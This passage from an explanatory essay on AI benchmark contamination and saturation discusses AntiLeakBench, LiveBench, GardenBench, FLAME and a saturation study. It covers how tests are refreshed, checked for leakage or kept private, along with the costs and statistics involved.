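*AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) automates its updates using Wikidata, a public database of facts with start and end dates. A program looks for a fact that changed after a model's training cutoff. For example, the footballer Lionel Messi's team changed from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami in July 2023. The program finds a Wikipedia article revised after the change, checks that its summary names both the player and the new team, and fills in a template to produce the question "What sports team is Lionel Andrés Messi a member of?" The model gets the article along with the question.

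The result resembles the bigger-boat variant of the river puzzle, except that a change in the world, rather than an edit to the question, makes the old answer wrong. A model that relies on memory gives the old answer. The multiple-choice version includes that answer as an option, so evaluators can count how often this happens.

Most of the 12 models the team tested did worse on facts from after their cutoffs than on facts from before. GPT-4o mini's scores were steady until its cutoff in October 2023 and then fell. Mistral Nemo's share of correct choices dropped from 91.0% to 85.5%, while its share of outdated choices rose from 6.4% to 13.3%.

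Wu and colleagues conclude that memory had inflated the scores on older facts, but it also seems to have hurt the model on newer ones. The model's memory agrees with the article before the cutoff and contradicts it afterwards. Mistral Nemo's outdated choices rose by more than its correct ones fell, so its memory seems to have misled it as well as no longer helping it. A model with no memory of Messi might do better on the new question than one that remembers him in Paris.

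The team also calls the questions "strictly contamination-free", which is too strong. Messi had announced the move in early June 2023, more than a month before the start date in Wikidata. A model with a cutoff in late June could have been trained on reports of it, and the program would still have treated the fact as new.

Human checkers found the right answer in 96.7% of AntiLeakBench's simple questions and 97.3% of those that chain several facts together. People first had to choose the types of fact and write the templates, but updates need no further human writing or labelling. This makes the benchmark very good at keeping up with model training. It seems to do poorly at staying difficult for models, at least in its multiple-choice form, where GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both averaged 94.7% on older and newer facts combined. When they had to write the answer themselves, GPT-4o gave an exact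 match 77.2% of the time and GPT-4o mini 69.7%, but exact matching also penalises correct answers in different words.

### Keeping to a schedule

LiveBench covers a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and data analysis, and takes many of its questions from recent sources. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *LiveBench* page, the team refreshes the whole set every six months and delays publishing the newest questions. The tasks and scoring stay the same within each release, according to Epoch AI's *LiveBench* page, so results from the same release are comparable.

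The record of updates is hard to reconstruct from secondary sources. Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark* page describes monthly updates, but gives 25 April 2025 as the latest release at the time of writing. Even timely updates don't help evaluators who keep using an old version. In June 2026, LLM Stats was still adding or revising results on *LiveBench 20241125*, its leaderboard for the November 2024 release. With a nine-month gap, any model released since August 2025 could have trained on that version if its questions were public by then.

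Updates also require human work. Wu and colleagues report that two other regularly updated tests, RealTimeQA and KoLA, had barely changed recently, which they attribute to the labour involved. They also note that a newly published exam question may reuse older material. Dating each question helps with the labour because evaluators can reuse one collection, though new questions must still be added. LiveCodeBench dates its programming problems so that a model can be tested only on those released after its cutoff, according to systems-analysis.ru.

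Quick updates leave less time to find mistakes. Bench Labs' *The 7-2026 generation* describes a small project's new test set for July 2026, in which a program checks every mathematics answer. It also reports that a bug had inflated June's scores in three categories. Comparing those scores with July's would therefore have mixed the effect of the fix with any real change in the models.

Cummins-Mburu and colleagues run GardenBench every day, giving each model the same private set of about 105 tasks to detect changes in the models after release. In late July 2026, for example, they saw a slight drop in GPT-5.6 Sol's performance shortly before OpenAI announced that it had changed the model.

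In their late August results, models also swap places from day to day. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%, a difference of about one task, so some swaps would happen even if neither model changed. The team ran the most expensive models less often to save money, so there are few results for the top models. Repeating the test daily is a sensible way to notice a sudden decline, but it doesn't keep the questions newer than the training data. If developers keep and train on what users send them, each run exposes the same questions again.

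### A test for guessing the missing option

*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes FLAME, which turns textbooks into multiple-choice questions on machine learning and finance. Gemini 3.1 Pro works out a chain of reasoning from a chapter, then writes a question that requires it. Claude Opus 4.6 checks each step and the finished question. FLAME produced 1,854 questions in about eight days, for $515 in model calls.

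To look for contamination, the team hid one of a question's wrong options and asked a model to guess it from the question and the options that came before it. A correct guess suggests that the model has seen the question before, since the question's text doesn't determine which wrong options its author chose. The team used only short options, such as numbers or phrases of up to five words, and counted exact matches. Sun and colleagues had used a similar check to find models that appeared uncontaminated.

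All three models in this experiment guessed correctly far less often on FLAME than on three existing tests, as we would expect with brand-new questions. The models couldn't have memorised FLAME, so their few correct guesses must come from patterns in the options, such as "None of the above" always being last. We can't tell from this result how long FLAME will stay clean, but an evaluator who repeats the check in a year can use it as a baseline.

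Human work remained the larger cost. Two experts spent 118 hours checking 290 questions, about 24 minutes each. At $100 an hour, that would cost $11,800, about 23 times as much as the model calls. The program wrote the test in eight days, but checking every question would take the same two people more than nine working weeks.

In random samples, they found wrong answers in 3 of 100 machine learning questions and none of 102 finance questions. These error rates are low for a test that requires this much reasoning, although the samples are small.

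FLAME's difficulty is less impressive. Islam and colleagues define difficulty as the best model's error rate and report 28.3% for machine learning. But their topic-by-topic results give Gemini 3.1 Pro an average accuracy of about 98%, so its error rate is closer to 2%. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 89% and GPT-5.4 about 87%. Gemini also wrote the questions, so some of its lead may be self-bias. It made slightly fewer errors than the 3% of wrong reference answers in the sample would predict, which could be chance or could mean that Gemini repeats its own mistakes. In either case, the test has almost no room to measure further improvement in Gemini.

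### Learning the pattern instead of the answers

A generator that makes test questions can also make training data, and REVERSEMATH uses its generator for both. Developers can then train a model on thousands of similar questions without showing it any from the test.

For example, a model that trains on 10,000 completed versions of the phone-bill template can learn to calculate *tp* + (*n* − *t*)*q* and will get any fresh version right. It can work out phone bills without having memorised the answers, but evaluators who treat its score as a measure of how well it solves word problems in general will overestimate that ability.

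One proposed check is to publish some of a generator's questions, keep others private, and compare a future model's scores on the two sets. This can detect memorised questions, but not a memorised pattern, because both sets contain the pattern. To detect a memorised pattern, evaluators need questions on the same skill from a different generator. In the invented example below, all three sets are equally hard for a model that has trained on none of them.

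| Questions | What raises the score | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Published, same generator | ability, pattern and memorised answers | 85% |
| Private, same generator | ability and pattern | 78% |
| Private, different generator | ability | 65% |

Memorised answers account for 7 points of the inflation and the pattern for 13, so an evaluator who compared only the first two rows would miss most of it. Detecting the 7-point gap with a probability of 80% would take about 480 questions in each set, which is practical with a generator unless the tasks are expensive to run.

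The best direct test would be to train a model on one batch of variants, then test it on a second batch from the same generator and on variants from a different generator. Related experiments give mixed evidence. In Adversarial NLI, training on earlier rounds hardly helped with new ones, but people wrote the new rounds to fool a model already trained on the earlier ones. A generator with fixed instructions doesn't adapt in this way. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's experiment, a simple model trained on MNLI did much better on new machine-written questions that imitated MNLI's style than on those written to avoid its familiar clues.

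These results suggest that evaluators should change the generator as well as the questions. They could add new templates, write new rewriting instructions or use a different model to generate the questions. That takes human effort again, though much less than writing every question by hand. This approach also works only for skills that a program can break into adjustable parts. A program can change the numbers in a physics problem more easily than it can vary the judgement needed to choose the next experiment.

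### How soon do tests stop separating models?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 language benchmarks and classed 29 as highly saturated, meaning the leading models' scores were too close to tell apart reliably. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The difference between the age groups wasn't statistically significant, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, also treats it as only suggestive.

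These percentages depend heavily on a choice in the formula. If the best model scores *s*₁, the fifth-best scores *s*₅, and the test has *n* questions, the index is:

saturation = exp(−((*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE)²), where SE = √((*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅))/√*n*)

SE estimates how much the gap between two models could vary by chance. The usual formula divides by *n*, but this one divides by √*n*, so a test of 1,000 questions counts as if it had about 32. The team did this to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results.

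If the top score on a 1,000-question test is 90% and the fifth-best is 86%, Akhtar and colleagues' index is 0.79, and anything from 0.7 upwards counts as saturated. The usual formula would give 0.0005, in the lowest of their five categories. When they tried the usual formula on their data, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the overall ranking changed little. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

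It also uses a single snapshot of the scores, so it doesn't measure how long each benchmark took to saturate. Five models that all score around 30% would get a high index, so a high index doesn't necessarily mean that models have mastered a test.

Comparing benchmarks by how they were made would be the most useful result for people choosing how to write a test, but differences in age complicate the comparison. Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Fully synthetic ones were also less saturated, but they were too new for a fair comparison. The 14 benchmarks built from templates didn't differ significantly in saturation from the other 46. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula gives a larger test a lower saturation index for the same scores.

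The team recommends regular updates and cites Dynabench as an example of a design that resists saturation. The argument is reasonable, but the study doesn't compare updated tests with fixed ones.

### Keeping the questions private

An evaluator who can't keep writing new questions can hide the ones they have. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and advise against relying on secrecy alone. Only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to rule out a large effect. Secrecy is meant to keep questions out of training data, but even a perfectly hidden test will saturate if models learn to do the task.

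Hand-written questions are worth keeping private because they cost so much to replace. At the earlier illustrative price of $49 each, 500 variants cost about $24,000. Replacing a public set every nine months would cost about $33,000 a year, while a private set that lasted three years would cost about $8,000 a year. But if models master the questions within a year, the private set also needs replacing and most of the saving disappears.

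The main drawback of keeping a test private is that outsiders can't check the questions. FutureHouse could find errors in the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam only because the questions were public. If the exam had been entirely private, those errors would probably have kept lowering the scores of models that gave the right answer. Outsiders also can't tell whether a private test contains implausible questions or favours the model that wrote them.

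Evaluators can reduce this problem by publishing a random sample and never using those questions again. If checkers find 5 faulty questions in a sample of 100, between 2% and 11% of the whole set is probably faulty. Evaluators can also publish each set when they retire it, much as LiveBench delays the release of its newest questions. Outsiders can then find the mistakes, but only after people have used the scores.
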